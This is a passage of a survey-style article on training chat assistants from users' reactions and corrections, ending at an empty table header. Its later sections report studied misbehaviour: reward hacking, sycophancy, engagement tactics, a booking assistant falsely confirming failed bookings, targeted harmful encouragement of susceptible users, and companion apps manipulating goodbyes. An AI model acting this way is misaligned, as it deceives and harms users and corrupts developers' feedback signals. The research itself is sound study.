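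Some unrelated messages produced weakly positive credits instead of zero, particularly on tokens the model had been unsure about. The researchers infer that the model often treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly positive evidence about the previous answer. This is a much weaker form of CONQUER's error, but it could matter over millions of conversations. If the model guesses a date incorrectly and the user moves on without noticing, training may make the model slightly more confident in the guess.

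These plots are illustrations, and the researchers did not train a model on deliberately mismatched messages. The closest substitute is the run on random WildChat conversations, where many messages were presumably unrelated to the answer. The gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large as with selected conversations, and the score on hard prompts fell slightly, so irrelevant messages weakened the training signal but did not eliminate it.

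A message can also be relevant but uninformative. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that feedback on failed tasks often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure, and that self-distillation on such feedback can make a model worse unless the model first identifies the cause. Approval can also penalise a correct answer. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a critic that confirms a correct solution without repeating it. After reading this praise, the model favours other wordings of the solution, so the original receives negative credit throughout. A user's "that's right, thanks" might have the same effect.

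Self-distillation has also been unstable in other settings. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that in mathematics it can suppress words such as "wait" and "hmm", which help a model detect its own mistakes. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that performance dropped significantly when the training data changed between stages, as a product's conversations could. None of these four studies trained on users' messages, so the same problems may not occur with conversation logs, but they are worth checking for.

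Some developers combine the wording of the user's next message with a plain score, as Wang and colleagues did in the OpenClaw experiments. Their second model writes a hint for self-distillation only if the user's message contains a real correction. With a shared model, learning a preference took 29.7 sessions from hints alone, about twice as many as from scores alone. Hints carry more information, but only some messages yield one, while almost every message can be scored.

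### Separating the parts of a message

Ordinary self-distillation would use a whole message to judge the old answer, even the request for an unrelated poem in Li and colleagues' example. Their system, SLIFT, first has the model split the message into separate points, then compares each point with the original request and gives it one of three labels:

- A **fix** is something that every fully correct answer to the original request must satisfy.
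- A **refinement** is compatible with the request, but a fully correct answer could leave it out.
- Everything else is **null**, including new requests, contradictions and remarks too vague to act on.

In the example message, the corrected fact and the length limit are fixes, the kitchen analogy is a refinement and the poem is null. Whether a message is a fix or a refinement depends on the original request, not on how firmly the user insists. "I said YES or NO only" is a fix because the user had already asked for a yes or no answer. If the user had only asked whether water is wet, the same demand for one word would be a refinement.

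SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first changes how the assistant normally answers by learning the fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second receives the request and the first add-on's draft, then either keeps the draft or suggests a refinement. For example, when a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard, the second add-on suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan the email.

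In WildFB, the collection of real reactions that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as null. By this count, only about a fifth of what users write after an answer should change the assistant's default behaviour. A separate language model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels of each kind, but no human checked them.

Li and colleagues then trained two models on 15,000 examples from WildFB.

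| Training | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Ministral3-14B: IFEval | Ministral3-14B: AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes and refinements, both as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Full SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

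Li and colleagues found that self-distillation on the whole message made both models worse, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had used it to improve one of them, Qwen3-8B. The two teams selected their conversations differently, and Li and colleagues trained an add-on instead of the full model. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so developers can't yet assume that training on whole messages won't make a model worse.

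The evidence that refinements should not become defaults is mixed. Adding them to the default behaviour cancelled most of Qwen's gain but made almost no difference to Ministral. There is clearer evidence that a system must learn when to leave a draft alone. When the researchers trained the second add-on only on cases that needed a refinement, Qwen's IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2, because unnecessary edits can break instructions that the draft already followed.

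### A direction for each user

SLIFT's second add-on adapts to the request but not to the user. *UPSHIFT* learns a separate adjustment for each user and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It relies on a user's corrections improving the answer on average, even if some of them don't.

As a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. UPSHIFT averages the activations over the first answer in a conversation and over a later answer, then subtracts the first average from the later one. It averages these differences over all of a user's conversations to get a vector *v*, which points from the answers the user first received towards those they steered the assistant to. When the same user asks something new, the system adds α × *v* to the activations, with α setting the strength. If a user keeps asking for derivations, answers to their new questions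 should include more derivations from the start, without anyone having to write that preference down.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the assistant. A language model given each user's profile then compared answers on ten new topics. With the best settings, the answers' Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, rose from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. Answers with a lead that large would win about four comparisons in five.

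Much of this improvement may have come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, which a developer could have made for everyone. When the researchers gave five of the users a vector learned from someone else, the ratings were only 32 to 105 points lower than with the user's own. These figures come from separate sets of comparisons, so they can't be subtracted directly from the total gain of about 240 points.

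A single vector also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as short emails but detailed reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can in principle learn such conditions because it changes the model itself. It also adapted quickly in a test with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, the user preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. The judge in this test considered only style and had instructions to ignore factual errors.

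Simulated users probably make all these methods look better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues had a language model assess the first piece of feedback in each conversation. It rated 97% of the simulated feedback in one benchmark as relevant, specific and possible to act on, but only 50% of the real feedback in WildFB.

### When to change the model for everyone

A correction should change the model for everyone if it would improve the answer for anyone who sent the same request. Corrected facts, code that now runs and instructions the assistant had overlooked usually meet this test, and Li and colleagues call them fixes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that slightly less than half of negative feedback applies this widely.

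The rest needs a narrower update, but not always a personal one. Some refinements suit a situation, like the bullet points for a busy manager, and a model can learn them for similar requests from anyone. Others depend on a fact about the user that the request doesn't reveal, as with the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe. SLIFT instructs its second add-on not to assume such preferences. These corrections belong in a note, a vector or a separate copy of the model that affects only that user.

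Style is harder because people disagree about it. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. Training the shared model on every request to be brief would improve answers for the first group but make them worse for the second. Users disagreed much less about tone, with 85% preferring serious, formal answers and 5% casual ones. A formal default is reasonable, provided the assistant can still adapt to the minority.

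Models can apply even a purely personal correction too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and found that models given them also changed their behaviour where the instruction didn't apply. To prevent this, the researchers generated three kinds of practice request. For a user who wants only code in reply to Python coding questions, the first kind is a request the instruction covers, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python". The second looks similar but falls outside the instruction, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", and the third is unrelated, such as a question about the Haitian revolution. The researchers trained the model to follow the instruction on the first kind and to answer the other two as before. This reduced overgeneralization by 30% compared with putting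 the instruction in the prompt, while the model followed the instruction about as well.

If a developer treats a general correction as personal, other users will keep getting the same error until someone corrects it for them too. Treating a personal correction as general changes everyone's answers to suit one person, and most of the people affected won't know why. A correction can also be false, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones. One safeguard is to change the shared model only when many users independently make the same correction, as Alexa's system did with rephrased requests. This is harder for a chat assistant because its users rarely send identical requests, so a developer would first have to decide which corrections count as the same.

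## Does training on users' replies help?

Researchers disagree about whether training on the wording of users' complaints improves a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved some models by self-distillation on users' messages, but training on answers rewritten to suit a complaint has worked less consistently. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on rewritten answers helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints are a strong signal and that the automatic judges in these tests don't detect the improvement.

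### New answers to criticised requests

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which their automatic labeller had found negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each criticised request. They gave it only the request for the plain rewrite, and added the original answer and the complaint for the informed rewrite. If a user had asked for a plot and then for a label on its y-axis, the informed rewrite could include the label from the start.

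GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models these users had talked to, so both rewrites should have beaten the original answers. The researchers chose it because no logs were available for newer models and older models were poor at using feedback.

The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored the answers in two ways, using either the original request alone or the request followed by the complaint, which gave more information about what the user wanted. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair scored higher.

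| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite against original answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed rewrite against original answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Informed rewrite against plain rewrite | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Original model's next answer against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

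The informed rewrites did address the users' complaints, since they scored much better when the reward model could see those complaints. But even then they won only 48% of comparisons with plain rewrites on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, and they lost by a wide margin when the complaints were hidden.

The last row concerns the answers users received after complaining. *UPSHIFT* assumes that, on average, users prefer these to the answers they complained about. When shown the complaint, the reward model scored the later answer higher in 74% of WildChat cases but only 58% of LMSYS cases, where over half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small early chat model.

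GPT-4o-mini received the weaker model's answer only when writing the informed rewrites. It may have kept some of that answer's structure and mistakes, which could have put those rewrites at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the complaint.

The labeller was also unreliable, so many of the "complaints" were probably ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks for a summary and then for a French translation. If the labeller mistakes the second message for a complaint, the informed rewrite may answer the first request in French. A low score for that rewrite would be correct, but it would not be evidence about the value of real complaints.

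### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They compared three kinds of training data: plain rewrites of answers chosen at random, plain rewrites of criticised answers, and informed rewrites of criticised answers. They trained each version five times and averaged the scores.

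GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by people. WildBench has 1,024 harder requests from the same source as WildChat, and the researchers used 500 of them.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: plain, random | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
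| LMSYS: plain, criticised | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: informed, criticised | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: plain, random | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: plain, criticised | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: informed, criticised | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, training on informed rewrites from WildChat gave both models their best scores, raising Vicuna's from 6.09 to 6.86. On WildBench, informed rewrites did worse than plain rewrites of random answers in all four comparisons, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on polarity alone, with KTO, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

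The researchers had also hoped that criticised answers would show where a model most needed training. With plain rewrites, choosing criticised answers instead of random ones helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and helped neither on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting results. The first is that informed rewrites may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. The second is that the training may have taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which could make them follow detailed instructions less closely. WildBench requests average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and usually state clearly what the user wants.

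The second explanation fits the way the researchers built the data. Each training example paired the user's first request with an answer shaped by the user's second message, which the trained model never saw. The model could learn a better answer when the second message corrected an error, but when it added a personal preference, the model learned to give everyone something that one person had wanted.

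GPT-4 graded one answer at a time, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) cautions that such grades may miss subtle differences between answers. Missing subtle differences can't by itself explain a deficit as large as Mistral's 24 points on WildBench, though a consistent preference by GPT-4 for some other style could. The result for Vicuna didn't depend on the grading instructions. With WildBench's instructions instead of MT-Bench's, Vicuna scored 0.1 after training on informed rewrites from WildChat and 4.8 after training on plain rewrites of the same criticised answers.

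### Planted errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues set out to test feedback on answers known to be wrong. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, along with the answers of OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error:

- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It left out a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits a deletion to inactive accounts.
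- It swapped one name or number for another, such as the programming library numpy for pandas.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

Human annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and judged 92% of them clearly wrong. In a separate set of creative writing tasks, only 59% of the changes made the answer wrong, so the main results exclude those tasks.

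Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints about each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. Both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so this comparison isolates the complaint's effect better than Liu and colleagues' did. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint.

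The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations.

| Feedback | Revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The figures shown here for Qwen3-8B on planted errors come from the paper's text, while its tables list 49.2% and 80.8%. The gain is above 30 points in both.

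In the main test with planted errors, the complaint explained how to fix the mistake, so its benefit is unsurprising. The researchers therefore also tried vaguer complaints on a smaller sample. A complaint that identified the problem but not the solution raised the share of errors resolved by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. A bare "wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10 points. But in one breakdown, a bare "wrong" lowered Gemini's success with reversed causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because the model changed something that had been right.

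### When the judge misses the fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an LLM judge to pick the better of each informed revision and its plain counterpart. The judge wasn't shown the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, it chose the plain version in 37.8% of cases and the informed one in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. On real feedback, it preferred the plain versions from both models, much as Liu and colleagues' reward model had.

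Preferring the plain revision isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the error. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the informed revision resolved the complaint and the plain one didn't. On real feedback, the judge preferred the informed revision in 34% of such cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. On planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%.

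The judge could in principle recognise the planted errors, since it preferred o3's original answers to the faulty copies at least 96.6% of the time. But each copy differed from its original only in the error. Two separate revisions can differ in many places, which makes it easier to overlook a wrong name or a missing condition.

The researchers suspected that models are bad at judging problems they can't fix themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash choose between Qwen's revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback was right. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed the feedback.

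*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same weakness in a different test. Each judge underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it couldn't credit correct answers to questions it got wrong.

A much stronger judge may avoid most of the problem, though a developer working on the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use. In a small trial with GPT-OSS-20B as the revising model, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the informed revision in 95.2% of the cases where only that revision was right.

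Style also seems to mislead the judge. By another model's classification, feedback led to more changes of substance and fewer of style. The researchers then took Gemini's unsuccessful revisions made without feedback and revised them again, both with and without the complaint. The judge preferred the version revised twice without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time.

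Liu and colleagues' reward model has a similar bias. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on pairs of right and wrong answers written in different styles. It scored the right answer higher 71.3% of the time when the styles matched, but only 43.3% when the wrong answer was longer or had more formatting. This bias makes its scores for the rewrites less trustworthy, but doesn't show that the plain rewrites were longer or more polished.

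### How much the judge's mistakes explain

The reply shows that judges can overlook real corrections. This could explain the earlier results if it changes enough verdicts. The next table gives the judge's preferences for the three sets in which it favoured the plain revisions. The last two columns show what those preferences would be if the judge had chosen the informed revision whenever only that revision resolved the complaint.

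| Revisions | Informed preferred | Plain preferred | Informed, corrected | Plain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 37.8% | 31.9% | 33.8% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 51.8% | 47.6% | 40.7% |

The plain revisions would still be slightly ahead on planted errors. In just 205 of the 2,000 cases, the informed revision fixed the error and the plain one didn't, so most of the judge's preference must come from cases where both revisions fixed it or both failed. The plain revisions may really have been better in other ways, since a model without a specific complaint to address is free to improve anything.

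On real feedback, the correction would put the informed revisions ahead. But that result relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts about which revisions had resolved the complaint, and those verdicts were much less reliable on real feedback, where their agreement with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa) was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Kappa tends to be low when most verdicts are the same, so Gemini and the annotator may have agreed more often than 0.24 suggests, but the figure is still too low to support precise conclusions.

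Errors in these verdicts matter most in the cases the argument depends on. Suppose both revisions really resolved the complaint in 750 of the 1,000 real cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly failed one good revision in ten. It would then pass the informed revision and fail the plain one in about 68 of those cases (750 × 0.9 × 0.1), nearly a third of the 215 in which only Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision supposedly worked. Since both revisions worked in those 68 cases, the judge would not have been wrong to prefer the plain one.

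Whether a revision counts as resolving the problem also depends on the user's complaint. If a user "corrects" a true statement, only a revision that gives in to the user resolves the complaint, so the study counts a judge as wrong when it rightly prefers a revision that keeps the true statement. This is much less of a problem with planted errors, because the complaint there describes a known mistake. The researchers call the measure only an approximation of real feedback.

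The researchers had also filtered the real cases, keeping only the 47.9% of negative feedback that Gemini 3 Flash judged relevant to everyone. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter. The two results are therefore compatible, since general corrections could be useful even though mixing them with personal wishes and mislabelled requests makes a model worse.

The criticism of judges also applies better to some of Liu and colleagues' results than to others. Informed rewrites won only 19% or 9% of comparisons when the reward model wasn't shown the complaint, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge wasn't shown it either. When Liu and colleagues included the complaint, the informed rewrites still didn't come out ahead. A missing complaint can't explain that result, though the reward model may still have failed to detect some fixes.

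Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. They expect their findings to apply to training, but learning a better answer to one request does not necessarily make a model better at others. A model that learns to use pandas instead of numpy in one program may learn something about Python libraries, or it may only memorise that program.

### Other training results

Jin and colleagues' experiment is closer to the disputed question because it compared training on rewrites made with the feedback to training on rewrites made without it. Using the feedback gave better results, but only language models judged the comparison. If such judges undervalue feedback, the true benefit may be larger, though the experiment can't show by how much.

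In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used users' complaints to raise the WildBench scores of Qwen2.5 models. They took about 11,000 criticised answers from WildFeedback, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also used. For each criticised answer, the model generated a new one with the complaint as input, and DPO trained the model to prefer the new answer. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3.

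This doesn't show that the wording of the complaints helped. The criticised answers came from ChatGPT and the new ones from Qwen, so the model may have just learned to prefer its own improved style. The method also worked without complaints, when Qwen wrote new answers for UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored and no user had criticised. The larger model's WildBench score then rose by up to 7.6%, compared with 6.0% after training on the answers users had criticised.

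With WildFeedback, the researchers also tested a variant in which Qwen wrote both answers. For the preferred answer only, its prompt included the complaint and an instruction to improve. This comes closer to isolating what the complaint adds. Training on the full data lowered WildBench scores to 46.2 for the smaller model and 51.4 for the larger, while training on about 4,000 examples raised them slightly. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that two answers from the same model can be too similar to provide a clear signal.

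### An experiment that could settle it

A developer could settle much of the dispute by collecting a model's answers that drew complaints, having them rewritten in three ways, and training a copy of the model on each set of rewrites. People would first check that each message really was a complaint and decide whether it should apply to everyone. For the first set, the rewriting model would see the old answer but not the complaint. For the second, it would see both. For the third, it would see the old answer and a complaint from another conversation, to test whether any prompt to revise has the same effect.

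The developer would then test the copies on new requests with checkable answers, such as programs that must run and questions of fact. If the second copy did best, the content of complaints would be useful for training. If it matched the others, the benefit would come from rewriting in general. Repeating the experiment separately for general and personal complaints would test the competing explanations for Liu and colleagues' poor WildBench results. If personal wishes caused the damage, leaving them out should prevent it. If the model only looked worse because the judges were biased, the deficit should disappear on tests that don't use a judge.

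Some qualities can't be checked automatically, so the developer would also need to try the copies on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a trial at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor trained its coding model on users' reactions and compared it with an earlier version in a live A/B test. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users. The reported comparison also didn't include a version trained for the same amount on other data, so we can't tell from it how much the reactions contributed.

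Detecting a small benefit would take many answers. If one copy of the model got 70% of questions right and another 72%, the developer would need about 8,000 questions for each to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% level, or fewer if both copies answered the same questions. Having experts check that many answers would be expensive, though programs can check them cheaply where the questions allow it. An LLM judge would save only some of the expense of using experts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

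## What assistants learn when the signal becomes the goal

Training on users' reactions can make those reactions a worse measure of answer quality. In old logs from a model that wasn't trained to produce a particular reaction, fewer rephrasings indicate better answers if users rephrased less often after good ones. Once a developer rewards the absence of rephrasing, training favours any answer that doesn't lead users to rephrase, including a bad one that looks good.

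In the earlier running example, users rephrase after 10% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Suppose 10 of the 200 bad answers in a log are so plausible that each has only a 5% chance of being followed by a rephrasing. The expected rate for all bad answers is still about 38%, so the developer is unlikely to notice a problem in the log. But the plausible bad answers get a higher average reward than the good ones, because users don't rephrase 95% of the time, compared with 90% for good answers. If training makes most bad answers this plausible, the slope falls from about 0.3 towards −0.05. Once it drops below zero, bad answers get more reward on average than good ones.

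Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward without improving the quality that the reward stands for. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that rely on features that accompany good answers without making them good. Which features matter depends on which user behaviour the developer rewards.

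### Ways to get the reaction without the quality

An assistant rewarded for continuation can end every answer with a question or an offer, as BlenderBot increasingly did when Pang and colleagues selected its replies. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their AI companions did this constantly. When one man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, she asked him to describe the feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while.

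The habit seems less common in at least one general-purpose model. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reports soft follow-up offers in 4.31% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 shopping-related prompts. The count relied on set phrases, so it may have missed some offers, and the rate may differ for prompts that aren't about shopping.

Provocative or intimate replies can also keep people talking. When Pang and colleagues selected replies for their likelihood of getting any next message, controversial replies became more common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the messages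 didn't necessarily cause the extra length. But a rule like Chai's, which counts later messages, would still label these replies as good.

Flattery increases both ratings and continuation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward model first learns from people's judgements that agreeable answers score well, and the assistant then learns that agreeing reliably earns a high score. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

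An assistant can also withhold part of an answer. It could give the spreadsheet user a formula and mention only in the next turn that the formula swaps day and month. Under a continuation reward, this would earn more than giving the warning at once. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for such tactics, including cliffhangers, deliberately unfinished topics and remarks that make users feel guilty for being away.

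If the reward is the absence of complaints or rephrasing, an assistant gets the same reward for hiding a mistake as for avoiding it. The confident tone of the invented assistant C had this effect without any training. False assurances can also hide mistakes. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had encouraged his delusions for nearly a month. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its behaviour to OpenAI, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. Brooks could not see whether this had happened. The transcripts don't show what kind of training led to the promise.

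### Meta's Love reactions

Meta's experiment shows reward hacking in a model that real users talked to. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Emoji reactions are explicit feedback, although the researchers call this signal implicit. Users put one on about 0.1% of messages.

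The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would be active in days 8 to 14. They trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. It scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love. The model wrote four answers to each request and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on Love, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million requests in a live A/B test.

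| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is from about 1,000 hearts per million requests to 1,280. The smaller gain could plausibly be anything from 1% to 19%. According to the paper's introduction, the gain in hearts is compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score of the most heavily trained version fell by 16%. That score comes from another reward model, so it doesn't directly measure how useful people found the answers.

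A model trained to earn Love, the heart reaction users can give a message, learned to say goodbye at the wrong time. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said "bye" turn after turn. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on Love also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. Rewarding continuation instead would have pushed the model to prolong conversations.

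The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

Meta later had similar problems with thumbs-up reactions in its work on social chatbots. Nie and colleagues observed that users typically give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also often don't react to a clarifying question but reward the concrete answer that comes later. A reward model trained on these reactions therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question had made the good answer possible.

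### Learning which users to mislead

An assistant can also learn to treat users differently depending on what each one rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users because the experiment could have harmed real ones. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those ratings with KTO.

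In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, so through training it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and approved when the assistant encouraged them to give in. The model's answers were almost entirely unproblematic at first, but within a few rounds it learned to give that encouragement. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

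Most real users would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the second setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose the 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time.

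| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2%, sound advice for the rest | 80.2% |

The targeted strategy wins, and to the developer the change looks like a small improvement in satisfaction.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. For example, it questioned whether users really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

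Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help either, because its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulations exaggerate some of the risk. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which users who follow harmful advice always have a good experience, is unrealistic. The models were also small ones from 2024. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can teach targeting, but not how often this happens in products.

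### Companion apps and goodbyes

Chai rewards continuation, so its labelling rule marks a reply to a goodbye as bad if the user then leaves, however gracious the reply was.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, posing as a user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for tactics such as guilt, pressure or ignoring the goodbye. They classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and 31% with it. The category is broad, since about a third of the replies they classed as manipulative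 only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do.

The audit doesn't show why the apps responded this way. Training on engagement could explain it, but so could the companies' instructions or the characters' fictional personalities. Chai, whose researchers had published a method for training on continuation, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps that gave any.

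The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The wording of the neutral reply differed between the two experiments.

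| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
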